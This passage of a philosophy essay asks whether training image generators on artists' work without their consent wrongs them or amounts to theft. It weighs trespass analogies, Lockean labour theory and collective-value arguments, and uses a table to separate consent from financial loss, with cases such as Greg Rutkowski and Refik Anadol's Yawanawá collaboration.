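An example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein supports part of this answer. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps on your bed, and leaves everything clean and undamaged. You may never find out, and you are no worse off, but he has wronged you. Most people would call that trespass, though, and use "theft" only when something is taken. Goetze gives good reasons to think that training without consent can wrong an artist,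 but weaker reasons to call that wrong theft.

The comparison with a house is also imperfect because the owner kept the stranger out, while the artist invited everyone to look at her pictures. Whether she has been wronged therefore depends on whether that invitation covered training, so the case that she has been wronged relies more on Goetze's argument about what artists expect when they share their work than on Locke's theory.

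Locke's theory has problems of its own as a basis for rights in pictures. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) notes that the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone is not enough for copyright, although Goetze's argument is about ethics, not current law. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) warns against assuming that if something has value, someone must have a property right in it. It also doubts that unauthorised copying is wrong in itself, and predicts that stronger copyright would mostly benefit powerful companies at the expense of the artists it was meant to help.

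Other philosophers avoid the question of ownership and ask who produced the value. They compare training data to petrol, which even a well-designed engine needs. They argue that developers should pay for data as drivers pay for petrol, and that the money should go to the people who together produced the data. On this view, developers have taken an unfair share of a common product, which could be true even if no artist had become poorer.

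This argument avoids the replaceability problem because it doesn't depend on any one picture having mattered. But it gives illustrators no special claim, since people who posted holiday photographs also helped produce the value. A tax on developers would probably be a simpler way to share that value than billions of tiny payments. Developers can also reply that the public already receives a share through free or cheap pictures. Whether that share is fair is a question of justice, which can't be settled with figures for lost commissions.

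### Harm and consent vary independently

All four combinations of consent and loss are possible.

The Polish fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski never agreed to the use of his work for training. Goetze describes how users of Stable Diffusion found that adding his name to a prompt produced better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski says that interest in hiring him then fell, according to Goetze. Stability AI blocked the use of his name only after he objected in public. *Value in, garbage out* (Lossin, 2025), an essay critical of AI art, describes a collaboration at the other extreme. In 2023 the digital artist Refik Anadol combined drawings by Yawanawá artists from Brazil with data from the rainforest to produce 1,000 generated works to be sold as digital collectibles.

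| | Worse off on balance | No worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not agree to training** | Rutkowski, if he is right about the lost commissions | An amateur who never sells her drawings and finds them in a training set |
| **Agreed to training** | An illustrator who accepts $100 for the use of her portfolio, then loses $4,000 of commissions to the generator | The Yawanawá artists in Anadol's project, if they took part freely and lost no other work |

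If the generator depends on these people's work and someone gains from it, the relationships in the left-hand column are parasitic and those in the right-hand column are not. The complaint about consent applies to the top row. The amateur's relationship is not parasitic even though no one asked for permission, while that of the illustrator who took the $100 may be, even though she signed a contract.

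The two complaints also need different remedies. Asking permission would respect the amateur's wishes but wouldn't bring back the illustrator's clients. Paying the illustrator $4,000 would cover her loss, but paying the amateur wouldn't resolve her objection that a company used her drawings for something she didn't want.

Consent is rarely a plain yes or no in practice. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can agree to the use of their data for training but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. Suppose an illustrator licenses her drawings of animals for training, and years later a stranger uses the model to generate a campaign poster in her style for a party she despises. She may not have lost any clients because of the poster. But she couldn't have foreseen it when she agreed to the training, so her agreement doesn't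 settle whether it wrongs her.
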